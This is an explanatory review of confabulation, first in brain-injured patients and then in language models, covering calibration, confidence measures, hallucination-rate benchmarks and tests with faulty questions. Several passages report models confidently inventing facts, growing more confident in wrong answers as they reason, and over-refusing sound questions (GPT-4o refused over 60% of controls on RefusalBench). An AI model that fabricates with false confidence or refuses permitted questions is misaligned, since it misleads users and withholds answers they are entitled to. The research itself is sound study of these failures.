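Schnider explains the confabulations that patients act on as a failure of what he calls reality filtering. People constantly recall things unrelated to their present situation, and normally they sense without effort that these memories do not apply to it. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) attributes this sense to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the base of the frontal lobes. Patients with damage there, or in areas directly connected to it, may treat an old memory as if it described the present. A retired psychiatrist whom his team treated kept leaving therapy sessions because she believed she had patients to see.

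His group tests the filter with a long series of pictures, some of which appear more than once. In the first run, participants say which pictures are repeats, and can do so simply by noticing which ones look familiar. About an hour later they see the same pictures in a different order, and must again report only repeats within the current run. Now every picture looks familiar, so they have to sense whether they saw it in this run or the earlier one. The score is

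temporal context confusion = (false alarms ÷ hits in run 2) − (false alarms ÷ hits in run 1).

A patient with 30 hits in each run, but 3 false alarms in the first and 18 in the second, would score 18/30 − 3/30 = 0.5. In the 1996 study, every spontaneous confabulator who took this test had a larger increase in false alarms than any other patient or healthy participant.

The filter seems to work very early. In healthy people, the brain's electrical response to a picture from the previous run differs from its response to other pictures 200 to 300 milliseconds after the picture appears. Responses linked to recognising a picture come later, at 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider concludes that the brain marks a memory as irrelevant to the present before the person recognises its content. If so, a patient without the filter has no reason to doubt the memory. Thinking harder would not help much, since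 the memory already seems to concern the present before the patient starts thinking about it.

Asaf Gilboa, Morris Moscovitch and colleagues proposed a different explanation, the strategic retrieval account. In their view, people check the memories that a search brings up, and patients confabulate when this check fails to reject a wrong memory. Nahum and colleagues report that confabulating patients in this group's studies gave more false details than other patients about historical events and when retelling fairy tales and Bible stories. A faulty filter between present and past does not readily explain the errors in fairy tales.

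*Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010) supports the idea of a faulty check with a version of the Moses illusion. Participants judged statements such as one in which Moses, rather than Noah, takes the animals onto the ark. The wrong terms varied in how closely they resembled the right ones. Patients had more trouble than healthy people rejecting closely related terms, whether or not they confabulated. Only the confabulators also accepted unrelated terms more often, which suggests that they are worse at catching even obvious errors, such as Nixon taking the animals onto the ark.

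### Tests of the two accounts

Nahum and colleagues tested memory, mental flexibility and reality filtering in 29 patients with amnesia. Ten patients acted on their confabulations, for example by trying to leave for work. One of them believed he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who both visited him regularly. These ten had an average temporal context confusion of 0.52, compared with 0.18 for the others.

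They also did worse on a second test of the filter. Patients saw two faces and had to predict which one would have a black disk on its nose. The disk stayed with one face for several trials, then failed to appear, which meant that it had switched to the other face. The patients who acted on their confabulations kept choosing the old face 74 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the others. Schnider sees the same failure in the psychiatrist, who kept looking for waiting patients despite never finding any.

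False answers to questions followed a different pattern. All nineteen patients who completed a questionnaire on which healthy people normally make nothing up confabulated at least once. The best predictor of how often they confabulated was how much they slowed down when switching between numbers and letters, a common test of mental flexibility. This slowing explained 70 percent of the variation. One of the two filter measures was also associated with confabulation, but only on questions about the patients' own lives and current circumstances.

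*Mechanism of disorientation* (2013) offers the most direct comparison. It tested both abilities with one picture-recognition task in 21 patients with similarly poor delayed recall. The patients had to sense whether a picture belonged to the current run and notice when it differed from the one they had seen. Only the first ability distinguished confabulators from other patients or was related to disorientation (confusion about the date, the place and one's situation).

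These results favour the filter account of why patients act on false memories, but the samples are small and much of the evidence comes from the group that devised the account. In *What does extinction have to do with confabulation?*, the same group (Schnider, Nahum and Ptak, 2017) links filter failure to this one form of confabulation after sudden, localised brain damage, not to other forms or to the confusion of dementia. A faulty check on content may still explain false answers about history or Bible stories. People therefore probably have at least two checks on a memory, one on whether it applies now and one on whether it is accurate, and a patient can lose one while keeping much of the other.

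### When the question has no answer

According to an old explanation, patients confabulate to fill gaps in memory and avoid embarrassment. If they do this generally, they should also make up answers to questions about things that do not exist, since no one has memories of those things. Schnider and colleagues mixed 15 such questions ("Who is Princess Lolita?", "Where is Premont?") with 15 about real people, places and words, and told patients only to answer as well as they could. Nahum and colleagues later used a similar questionnaire.

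| Study | Group | People | Average number of fake questions answered, out of 15 | Highest individual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schnider and colleagues | Healthy people | 12 | 0.8 | 3 |
| | Patients who acted on confabulations | 5 | 3.2 | 8 |
| | Other patients with amnesia | 10 | 1.1 | 6 |
| Nahum and colleagues | Patients who acted on confabulations | 7 | 1.0 | 4 |
| | Other patients with amnesia | 18 | 0.4 | 5 |

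In both studies, the patients who acted on their confabulations answered more fake questions than the other patients. The differences were not statistically significant, but with five and seven such patients, the studies could easily have missed a real one. Even the group that answered the most fake questions on average left almost four-fifths of them unanswered. In the later study, 20 of the 25 patients answered none.

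Nahum and colleagues nevertheless found some support for gap-filling. Patients who answered more fake questions also gave more false answers on the main questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.69. But only 15 patients completed both, and the man with the helicopter story scored highest on each. Without him, the correlation calculated from the paper's table of patients is only about 0.30.

The main questionnaire also contained questions whose correct answer was "I don't know". Confabulated answers to these were so rare that the researchers did not analyse them separately. However, *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes a man, C, who had a raised score on such questions about events in his own life, as did an earlier patient.

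A possible explanation is that patients answer when something comes to mind. The name "Premont" brings up nothing, so the patient says "I don't know", as a healthy person would. A question about this morning brings up many remembered mornings, and a patient who cannot tell which is today's may describe the wrong one. This would fit Koriat's finding that people judge whether they know something by how much they can retrieve. It would also explain why the 19 patients gave an average of 6.1 false answers about their own lives and circumstances but only 0.8 about general knowledge. The two parts may have had different numbers of questions, though, so the averages are only roughly comparable.

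If the explanation is right, patients can confabulate freely and still recognise many questions they cannot answer. A test of only questions about invented people and places would greatly overstate how well they monitor themselves.

### Blindness that patients do not notice

In Anton syndrome, a person becomes completely blind without realising it, usually after a stroke that damages the visual areas on both sides of the brain. *When visual metacognition fails* (Michel, Gao and colleagues, 2024) traces the first description to the Roman philosopher Seneca, who wrote of a woman who kept asking to change rooms because she thought hers were too dark. In a modern case, a doctor held up a comb and the patient described a small exercise book. When the doctor suggested that the image might come from memory, the patient replied, "I do see that there is an exercise book". Language models also sometimes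 describe images that nobody has attached, though the cause may be different.

A patient can be unaware of a deficit without confabulating about what is missing. One man with Anton syndrome could not tell how many fingers his doctor was holding up but insisted loudly that he could see well. He did not describe imaginary objects, as some patients with the syndrome do.

Anton syndrome is rare, but unawareness of partial blindness is common. In hemianopia, a person loses half of the visual field, such as everything to the left of where they are looking. Michel and colleagues cite studies in which 19 to 88 percent of these patients did not notice the loss. Timing may explain some of this range, since the study that found 19 percent tested patients within a week of a stroke, while one that found 62 percent tested them within 24 hours. Most of the other figures were also above 50 percent. Unlike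 patients with Anton syndrome, people with hemianopia rarely confabulate, and they often accept the deficit once a clinician demonstrates it.

Michel and colleagues argue that people do not perceive the loss of vision directly. They have to infer it, which takes three steps:

1. They form an expectation of what they should be seeing.
2. They compare the expectation with what their eyes deliver.
3. They judge what any mismatch means for their own ability to see.

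If no mismatch registers, they go on believing that their sight is normal. The authors' slogan for this is "no news is good news".

Each step can fail. Stroke patients may lose the brain areas they would need to imagine normal vision, so they have no expectation to compare with what they see. In glaucoma, an eye disease that can narrow the visual field over 10 to 15 years, the expectation may shrink along with the sight. Some patients with Anton syndrome may mistake their own mental images for sight, so the comparison reveals no problem. And some have damage to the frontal areas that people probably use to revise beliefs about themselves.

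Visual hallucinations alone are not enough to cause unawareness of vision loss. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have vivid hallucinations after losing their sight, yet know that they are visually impaired. Michel and colleagues suggest that they can still distinguish images produced by their own minds from those that come from their eyes.

The account implies that a partial loss should sometimes be easier to notice than a complete one, because some working vision helps a person form an expectation. Several patients became aware of their deficit only as their sight began to return. One man who had lost all colour vision blamed poor lighting when coloured objects shown to him by doctors looked grey. He realised what had happened as his colour vision came back over two months. These cases fit the account but don't prove it, because other abilities may have been recovering at the same time.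 Michel and colleagues also leave open whether the account applies beyond vision.

It does seem to fit some failures of reading. In the experiment by Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein, the phrase "this stability" made a contradiction easier to find, probably because it led readers to expect an earlier mention of stability. A reader who notices nothing wrong may therefore have understood the text, or may have had no expectation for the text to violate.

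### Fluent speech with poor comprehension

Fluent aphasia, or Wernicke's aphasia, is closer to the comprehension failures of readers and language models. It usually follows damage towards the back of the left temporal lobe. Patients speak easily, with normal pace and intonation, but many of their words are wrong or invented, and they have trouble understanding what other people say. Many seem not to notice either problem, especially in the early stages. A patient may give a prompt, long answer that is unrelated to the question, then wait for the next question as if the conversation were going well.

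One likely reason is that people catch many of their own slips by listening to themselves, so damage to comprehension would also weaken this check on their speech. But awareness varies among patients, and some who understand little can still tell that their words are coming out wrong and get frustrated.

The condition shows that people can speak fluently without understanding what they have heard. A listener usually notices the problem quickly because the patient's reply makes little sense. When a language model misreads a question, its reply may still make sense, so the user has less evidence of the mistake.

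### The word "confabulation" for language models

People usually call a language model's false statements "hallucinations". Some prefer "confabulations", which describes the output better. A hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, while a confabulation is a false account. The account is typically fluent and plausible, so a listener without independent knowledge cannot tell it from a true one, as MG's radiologist could not. A model that has to defend a false statement may add another, much as Henry did when he said his children were adopted. "Confabulation", unlike "lie", does not imply an intent to deceive.

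The word "confabulation" is misleading when people take it to explain the error. Patients confabulate because an injury or illness has disrupted something that used to work. A model can make false statements without any damage, because it produces true and false sentences by the same process of choosing likely words. Patients also confabulate mostly about their own lives, drawing on real memories, whereas models have no comparable store of personal experience and make many of their false statements about the outside world or a document. Finally, patients may recover. Schnider reports that they stopped confabulating as they regained the ability to tell which pictures belonged to the current run. A model does not recover with time, so its developers have to change its training or the system around it.

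Defenders of the word "confabulation" can reply that it has a broader meaning. *Stranger than Fiction* distinguishes the clinical symptom from a much more common, non-clinical kind. Researchers define this kind by how the claim falls short as knowledge, and it doesn't require brain damage. Under this definition, most of the differences between patients and models are no longer objections to using the word for models. But researchers disagree about which shortcomings all cases share, so the broader word conveys less about what went wrong.

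On either meaning, a confabulator is unaware that the account is false, and nobody can establish that from the account alone. A model that makes an error might have no internal sign of it, or might have one that does not affect its answer, perhaps because its training rewarded confident replies. Calling both cases confabulation assumes that the model is unaware of its error, which researchers are trying to test by looking for such signs inside the network.

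The term "confabulation" also fits some failures of comprehension better than others. It may be apt when a model describes the results of a second drug trial that never took place, because the model has produced a false account. It fits less well when a model reports 20 milligrams because it took "second" in the wrong sense, since the model hasn't made anything up.

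## Calibration studies: does a model's confidence track whether its answer is right?

A model that makes something up may still signal that its answer is doubtful, such as by stating low confidence or answering differently when asked again. Most research on these signals uses clear questions with known answers, which are easy to grade. Such questions are better suited to studying gaps in knowledge than misreading, since test writers try to make them impossible to misread.

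### Ways of obtaining a model's confidence

The simplest source of a confidence estimate is token probability. Suppose a question asks who won a certain engineering award in 2010 and offers four names. The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the name it picks. If these probabilities run too high, researchers can correct them with temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a constant τ before applying softmax. They choose τ on a separate set of questions to minimize calibration error. With τ = 2, probabilities of 0.90, 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005 become about 0.67, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.05, which lowers the model's confidence without changing its answer.

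Token probabilities are harder to interpret when the model writes its answer freely. It may divide the probability among "Sugeno", "Professor Sugeno" and "It was Sugeno", so a low probability for one wording can just mean that there are several ways to give the same answer. Token probabilities are also less informative for models that reason before answering. Kumaran (2026) explains in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that such a model's uncertainty is spread over its reasoning. The answer's probability is often close to 1 by the time the model writes it. For many widely used models, outsiders cannot see the probabilities.

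Another method is to ask the same question repeatedly. If seven of ten sampled replies give the same answer, the confidence is 0.7. For open-ended answers, the researcher first groups replies that mean the same thing. Steyvers and Peters compare this method with a theory Koriat proposed in 2012, in which people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree. The method takes several times as much computation, and it misses errors that the model makes every time. Liu and colleagues cite work by Simhi and others, who found that models consistently produce some false answers with high certainty.

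Researchers can measure verbal confidence without access to the network by asking the model for a rating, but the ratings are coarse. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which more than 75 percent of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave better results. In most comparisons that Steyvers and Peters review, token probabilities separate right from wrong answers better than verbal confidence does.

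In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced two further measures, P(True) and P(IK). P(True) is the probability a model gives that its own answer is true. These judgments improved when the researchers first showed the model several of its own sampled answers. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability a model gives that it will answer a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. The researchers trained models to make this prediction. The predictions partly generalized to new kinds of task, but were poorly calibrated on them.

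P(IK) also rose when the researchers gave the model relevant source material. That rise is appropriate when the material fills a gap in the model's knowledge, but it could be misleading if the model has misread the question. P(True) could also be misleading if the model judges its answer using the same misreading.

### Overconfidence in people and models

Steyvers and Peters cite an experiment in which people and models did the same tasks. Both tended to be overconfident, and their confidence ratings separated right from wrong answers about equally well. In Steyvers and Peters' own example, GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, had an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions, which means that a randomly chosen right answer had about a 78 percent chance of being rated above a randomly chosen wrong one. In studies of text comprehension, unaided readers rank 64 percent of pairs correctly.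 This comparison doesn't show that the model had better insight, because GPT-3.5 was judging single answers to short questions, while the readers had to judge how well they had understood whole texts.

Other comparisons have had mixed results. According to Liu and colleagues, models were better than people at telling which of their own predictions of American football games were right, but experiments of this kind often used fewer than 50 examples. On an exam for professional coaches, models were underconfident. Across several other tasks they were mostly overconfident and, unlike people, had trouble adjusting their confidence after seeing how they had done.

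*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites a study in which every model overestimated its accuracy, by 20 to 60 percentage points. It also cites a study in which small models were overconfident throughout, while larger ones were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, as people often are.

That last pattern can arise without any monitoring. Suppose a model reports 80 percent confidence in every answer. It will look underconfident by 15 points on an easy test where it gets 95 percent right, and overconfident by 40 points on a hard test where it gets 40 percent right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy therefore depends heavily on the difficulty of the test, and conflicting reports of overconfidence need not mean that the models differ in how well they can tell when they are wrong. Post-training can also change a model's calibration, which adds to the variation.

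Steyvers and Peters also write that when a text reports what somebody else believes and how strongly, models are worse than people at keeping that person's belief apart from their own. A model could misjudge what "probably" meant to a speaker because it has its own view of the matter, and a rating of its confidence in the facts would not reveal the mistake.

### When longer reasoning makes self-assessment worse

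Several studies have found that reasoning before answering makes a model's confidence less accurate, even though it gives the model a chance to catch its own mistakes. In *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, Sha, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models from five series. Larger models reasoned better, but their confidence did not distinguish right inferences from wrong ones any better, and in some series the smallest models did this best. The researchers attribute the problem to long, fixed chains of reasoning. When they trained small models on the reasoning of large ones, the small models became worse at judging themselves too. But all the tasks involved manipulating digits, so the result may not hold for ordinary questions.

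*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) shows how this can happen on factual questions. In one case, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b began its written reasoning by expressing uncertainty, then recalled or invented details that supported its initial guess. It based each further step on text that included those details, and it grew more confident while its answer stayed wrong. When the model reasoned only a little, it was more likely to leave such questions unanswered.

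*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Because accuracy on these questions is zero by selection, the expected calibration error equals the models' average confidence. This error rose with effort, which means the models became more confident in their wrong answers. From low to high effort, it increased by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Anthropic's Claude. People also tend to report more confidence when they have longer to think, even if their answers don't change.

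A few hundred tokens of reasoning can make a model's confidence estimates worse. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on statements from reports by the United Nations' climate panel. The model had to estimate how much confidence the panel's experts had assigned to each statement. Its estimates were 6 points too high on average without reasoning, and 21.3 points too high with up to 384 tokens of reasoning. The test measured how well the model judges other people's evidence, which may differ from how well it judges its own answers.

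*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analyses 15,282 reasoning texts from 15 models. Training models to reason made them acknowledge uncertainty more often, which a user could mistake for better monitoring. But these acknowledgments often did not help predict whether the answer was right, and sometimes they were more common when it was right.

Reasoning models can keep too many of their answers or withdraw too many. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, 20 models answered questions and then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. A version of Qwen that answers directly withdrew its wrong answers 29.5 percentage points more often than its right ones. The difference was only 1.5 points for the corresponding reasoning version, which kept nearly everything. DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, withdrew between 91 and 99 percent of its answers, although nearly all were correct.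 Neither reasoning model's choices helped much in finding its errors.

In this battery, the ranking of models by accuracy was roughly the reverse of their ranking by how selectively they withdrew wrong answers. This may be partly noise. Each model took the battery only once, and in one part Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 99 percent of 98 questions correctly, so it had only one wrong answer to withdraw or keep.

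### How often leading models guess

In everyday use, a model has to decide whether to answer before anyone asks for its confidence. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. It defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined).

The rate therefore describes what a model does when it fails to give a right answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports the lowest rate, 4 percent, for Google's Gemini 4. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 percent, and a net score of 67 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). It must therefore have answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21 percent it did not get right.

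Earlier results come from the original version of the test, which included easier questions. The late-2025 figure for Gemini comes from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the figure for Opus 5 comes from its *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. The figures for Fable 5 and 5.1 come from a report by Artificial Analysis (2026).

| Model | Version of the test | Hallucination rate |
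|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Original | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | about 57% (calculated from accuracy and net score) |
| Gemini 4 | v1.1 | 4% |

Greater knowledge has not reliably made models more likely to decline to answer. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Fable 5, but it also guessed more often, and the two changes cancelled out in its net score. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor overall, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points. The drop from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4, by contrast, is so large that the change of questions is unlikely to explain it.

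Companies' own figures may not be comparable with these. For example, Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave the hallucination rate of its GPT-6 Astra as 4.2 percent and changed it to 2 percent later on launch day. Such a rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to 12 percent of all questions, but to about 57 percent of the questions it did not get right.

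A low hallucination rate does not prove good monitoring either, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate on the test, at 8 percent. To know whether a model declines the right questions, a researcher also needs to know which of them it would have answered correctly, but the model gives no answer to mark when it declines.

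### Answer first, then commit or abstain

Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, avoided this problem in June 2026 by splitting the task in two. In the first phase, the model answered a question and, in a separate step, rated its confidence, either from 0 to 100 or on a ten-step scale of verbal labels, with no hint that a second phase would follow. In the second phase, it was given its answer again and had to either commit to it, in which case a fictitious user would see the answer, or abstain, in which case the user would see "I don't know."

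The design comes from experiments on rats, which first choose between two options and then either wait for a reward or give up and start again. For the rats, waiting is itself the measure of confidence. Kumaran measured the models' confidence before the decision, and could therefore ask how well the same rating predicted two things: whether the answer was correct, and whether the model would commit to it. The difference is the decision–truth gap:

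gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness.

If confidence affects the decision only by tracking correctness, one might expect a gap close to zero.

Four models that answer without written reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, could abstain on two multiple-choice tests, one of general facts and one of science and mathematics. On both tests, every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

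| Measure of confidence | AUROC for correctness (range) | Median decision–truth gap |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 |
| Number from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 |

Stated confidence was thus a rather weak predictor of whether an answer was right and a much better predictor of whether the model would keep it. Token probability predicted both about equally well. The pattern remained when Kumaran removed a cautionary sentence from the instructions for the second phase.

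Four reasoning models gave similar results on four tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The gap for verbal confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, with a median of +0.16. Token probability again showed no consistent gap, but it is less useful for comparison here because the models had already settled on an answer during their reasoning. Where both measures were available, verbal confidence predicted correctness better in four of seven combinations.

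#### Could a simple cut-off explain the gap?

A gap alone does not prove that verbal confidence contains something unrelated to correctness. Suppose a model's rating were simply an imprecise estimate of its chance of being right, and the model committed to an answer whenever the rating exceeded 50. The rating would predict the decision to commit perfectly but correctness only imperfectly, which would produce a large gap.

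Kumaran therefore calculated how far each verbal rating lay above or below the value predicted from the token probability. If verbal confidence were only a noisy report of the same evidence, this difference should predict nothing. On the label scale, the difference predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed from token probability whatever it shared with the verbal rating, the remainder predicted correctness at 0.69 and the decision at 0.63.

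Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence mainly expresses "commit-readiness", the model's disposition to stand behind its answer. But the part of confidence that predicts commitment and not correctness might equally be a lasting error in the model's estimate of correctness. If some feature of an answer, such as its fluent wording, made the model overrate it in both phases, the overrating would predict whether the model keeps the answer but not whether the answer is right. The experiment does not separate these possibilities, and Kumaran names the search for such cues as an open question. Under either explanation, a stated 90 percent is better evidence that the model will stick to its answer than that the answer is right.

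Measurements inside Gemma 4 are consistent with this. A probe on the hidden state just after the answer predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94, although the model had not yet seen any mention of abstaining. A similar probe predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66.

### Does confidence cause a model to abstain?

A model's confidence could predict whether it abstains without causing the decision, since a hard question might lower its confidence and separately make it abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested for a causal link in four phases in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

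First, four models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and the researchers recorded both token probabilities and verbal confidence. In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The researchers then fitted a formula for the probability of abstaining:

P(abstain) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × difficulty), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

This gives the level of confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain. For example, if b₀ = 4 and b₁ = −10, and difficulty is left aside, that level is 0.4. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the alternatives, which included the question's topic and how easily a search could find relevant information. The researchers left out a fifth model, from Meta's Llama family, because it abstained only 4 percent of the time, so the findings apply to models that do abstain.

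In the third phase, the researchers intervened on Gemma 3. They took 25 questions that the model had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 that it had answered correctly with low confidence, and computed the average difference between its hidden states on the two sets. Adding this difference to the hidden states while the model worked on other questions made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more. In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models what level of confidence to require before answering, and the models' abstention rates changed accordingly.

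The intervention is strong evidence that something inside the model drives abstention, but it may not be purely confidence. The researchers chose the high- and low-confidence questions by subtracting the probability of abstaining from the probability of the best answer, so the difference they injected may include a tendency to abstain as well as confidence in an answer. In a follow-up analysis, the researchers attributed most of the effect to a shift of probability between the abstain option and the real answers, but this does not fully separate confidence from a tendency to abstain either.

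Verbal confidence also helped predict abstention in this study after the researchers controlled for token probability, although it was worse than token probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Together, the two studies suggest that models act on a form of confidence, and that part of that confidence has little to do with whether the answer is right. Making a model follow its confidence more strictly would not correct that part.

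The instructions in the second phase also warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although all of them had one. The models abstained because they did not know the answer. But an abstention alone does not show whether a model has found a fault in the question or a gap in its knowledge, because it would choose the same option in either case.

### From confidence in an answer to confidence in a reading

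Suppose a British tenant writes, "My lease ends on 03/04/2027. Which month do I have to move out?" A model reads the date in American order and answers "March", but the tenant meant April. High confidence is justified under the model's reading. "March" may have a token probability of 0.99, and ten sampled replies may all agree. P(True) will be high if the model checks its answer against the same reading, and P(IK) will be high because the message contains the date. If asked for its confidence, the model may report 99 percent.

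Suppose 900 American tenants and 100 British ones send messages of this kind, and the model always assumes the American order and reports 99 percent confidence. It answers 891 of the American messages correctly, missing nine for other reasons, and none of the British ones. The model is perfectly calibrated on the American messages alone, but across all 1,000 its accuracy is 89.1 percent and its calibration error is about 0.10. A test that spelled out the months would include none of the messages that cause this error, so its excellent result would not measure the model's calibration on them.

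This limit comes from using well-formed test questions, and the confidence measures themselves can sometimes help catch a misreading. If the model read the date in the British order in three samples out of ten, the split between "March" and "April" would be a reason to ask the tenant which month they meant. A low token probability could also be a reason to ask. Both measures depend on the model being unsure between readings, so neither helps if it makes the same mistake every time.

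Ordinary benchmarks presumably include some misreadings too. A model that gets a long science question wrong may have overlooked a "not", and if its confidence was low, it may have detected the problem. But the answer key shows only that the answer was wrong, so researchers cannot tell how many low ratings accompanied misread questions and how many accompanied missing knowledge. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* gives reason to expect that some errors do not lower confidence. On six of its questions, which were designed to mislead, 17 of the 20 models got every answer wrong, kept every answer and bet that each was right.

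If a marking key recorded what each tenant meant, a researcher could ask the model how sure it was that "03/04" meant 4 March. British tenants would mean 3 April, so a rating of 99 percent would count as an error for each of them, regardless of what the model knew about calendars.

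## Tests with faulty questions: unanswerable, incomplete or meaningless text

To mark a reply about the lease, a tester has to know what the tenant meant by "03/04". Marking is easier when a question has no right answer however it is read, so many researchers deliberately put a fault in the text. They might delete a fact that the question needs, or add a false one, and then count how often the model objects. They should also include sound questions as controls, to check whether the model objects to those too.

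### How testers make a question faulty

The design became common with SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that Pranav Rajpurkar, Robin Jia and Percy Liang published in 2018. It mixes questions that can be answered from a passage with questions that can't, and a model should answer only the first kind. Later tests covered other faults, such as ambiguity in AmbigQA (2020) and false premises in FalseQA (2023).

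Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, brought 20 datasets together, with more than 35,000 questions in all. They cover six situations in which a model should abstain:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the text lacks a necessary detail, as when someone asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram and leaves out the dog's weight;
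- it is unclear what the user wants.

For three of the datasets, the researchers copied maths and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. They kept the intact originals in the test as controls. A reply in any wording counts as abstention if it expresses uncertainty, asks for clarification or points out the fault.

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested models on answering questions from a source passage, as an assistant does when it looks up documents. They devised 176 ways to damage the passage or the question. One might give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million, and another might ask about a "Mars division" that the company doesn't have. Each kind of damage comes in three strengths. At the mildest, a careful reader can still work out the answer, and the model should give it. These mild cases are a stricter control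 than questions with no faults, because a model that refuses whenever something looks odd will fail them.

Faults that researchers plant in questions may differ from the mistakes people make naturally. For this reason, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, built a dataset called FaultyScience by asking about 100 students for science questions containing natural errors. Two annotators judged each of nearly 18,000 questions and disagreed about 13,198 of them, which suggests that whether a question is too faulty to answer is often a matter of opinion. The researchers drew their 1,000 test questions only from the 2,610 that both annotators considered unsolvable.

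### Which faults models notice

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether models from 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, abstained when they should. The models did so almost perfectly on one set of questions whose answers nobody knows, but almost never on MediQ, a set of clinical questions. They also had persistent trouble with false premises, matters of opinion and missing details. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, marked the answers and agreed with human markers 88 percent of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

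Larger models were not reliably better at declining faulty questions. On AbstentionBench, Llama models with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) abstained about as often as those with 8 billion. But on RefusalBench, the 70-billion version of Llama 3.1 gave about three times as many correct refusals as the 8-billion version. Qwen 1.5's rate of correct refusals stayed below 17 percent at every size.

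Muhamed and colleagues told models that they could refuse to answer, and gave them a code for each reason for refusing. A refusal counted as correct only if the model chose the right code. With a single source passage, Claude Sonnet 4 did best, correctly refusing 73.0 percent of the questions it should have refused. With several passages, its score fell to 36.1 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 did best with 47.4 percent.

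With a single passage, GPT-4o missed only 4.3 percent of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60 percent of the controls, which it should have answered. It often gave the wrong reason for refusing. Models that missed fewer faults tended to refuse more of the sound questions (a correlation of −0.78), so some of the apparent improvement in detection is just greater caution.

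The models also overused "missing information" as a reason. They chose it for about a quarter of all single-passage questions, often when the real fault was an ambiguity or a mismatch in the level of detail, such as a question about a whole city's average income when the passage gave two people's salaries. A user told that information is missing may look for another document when they only need to say which of two meanings they intended.

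#### An invented organ

Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) introduced MetaMedQA, the medical test with fictional and malformed questions, in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*. According to *Medmarks* (2026), the test has 1,373 multiple-choice items and adds two options to the usual four: "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". Some items are about the Glianorex, a fictional organ.

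*Jev in Medicine* (2026) compares a model called Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and gives separate results for each type of item. Neither model was warned that some questions had no answer.

| Correct choice | Items | Jev | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the medical options | 1,096 | 86.5% | 94.6% |
| "None of the above" | 115 | 53.9% | 73.9% |
| "I don't know or cannot answer" | 162 | 10.5% | 8.6% |

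GPT-6 Sol had more medical knowledge than Jev and was better at detecting when the right answer was missing from the list, but it was no better at detecting when a question had no answer. A model can choose "None of the above" by working out the answer and finding that it isn't listed. That method doesn't work for an unanswerable question, where the model has to find the fault in the question itself. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a reanalysis of MetaMedQA, also treats these as separate abilities.

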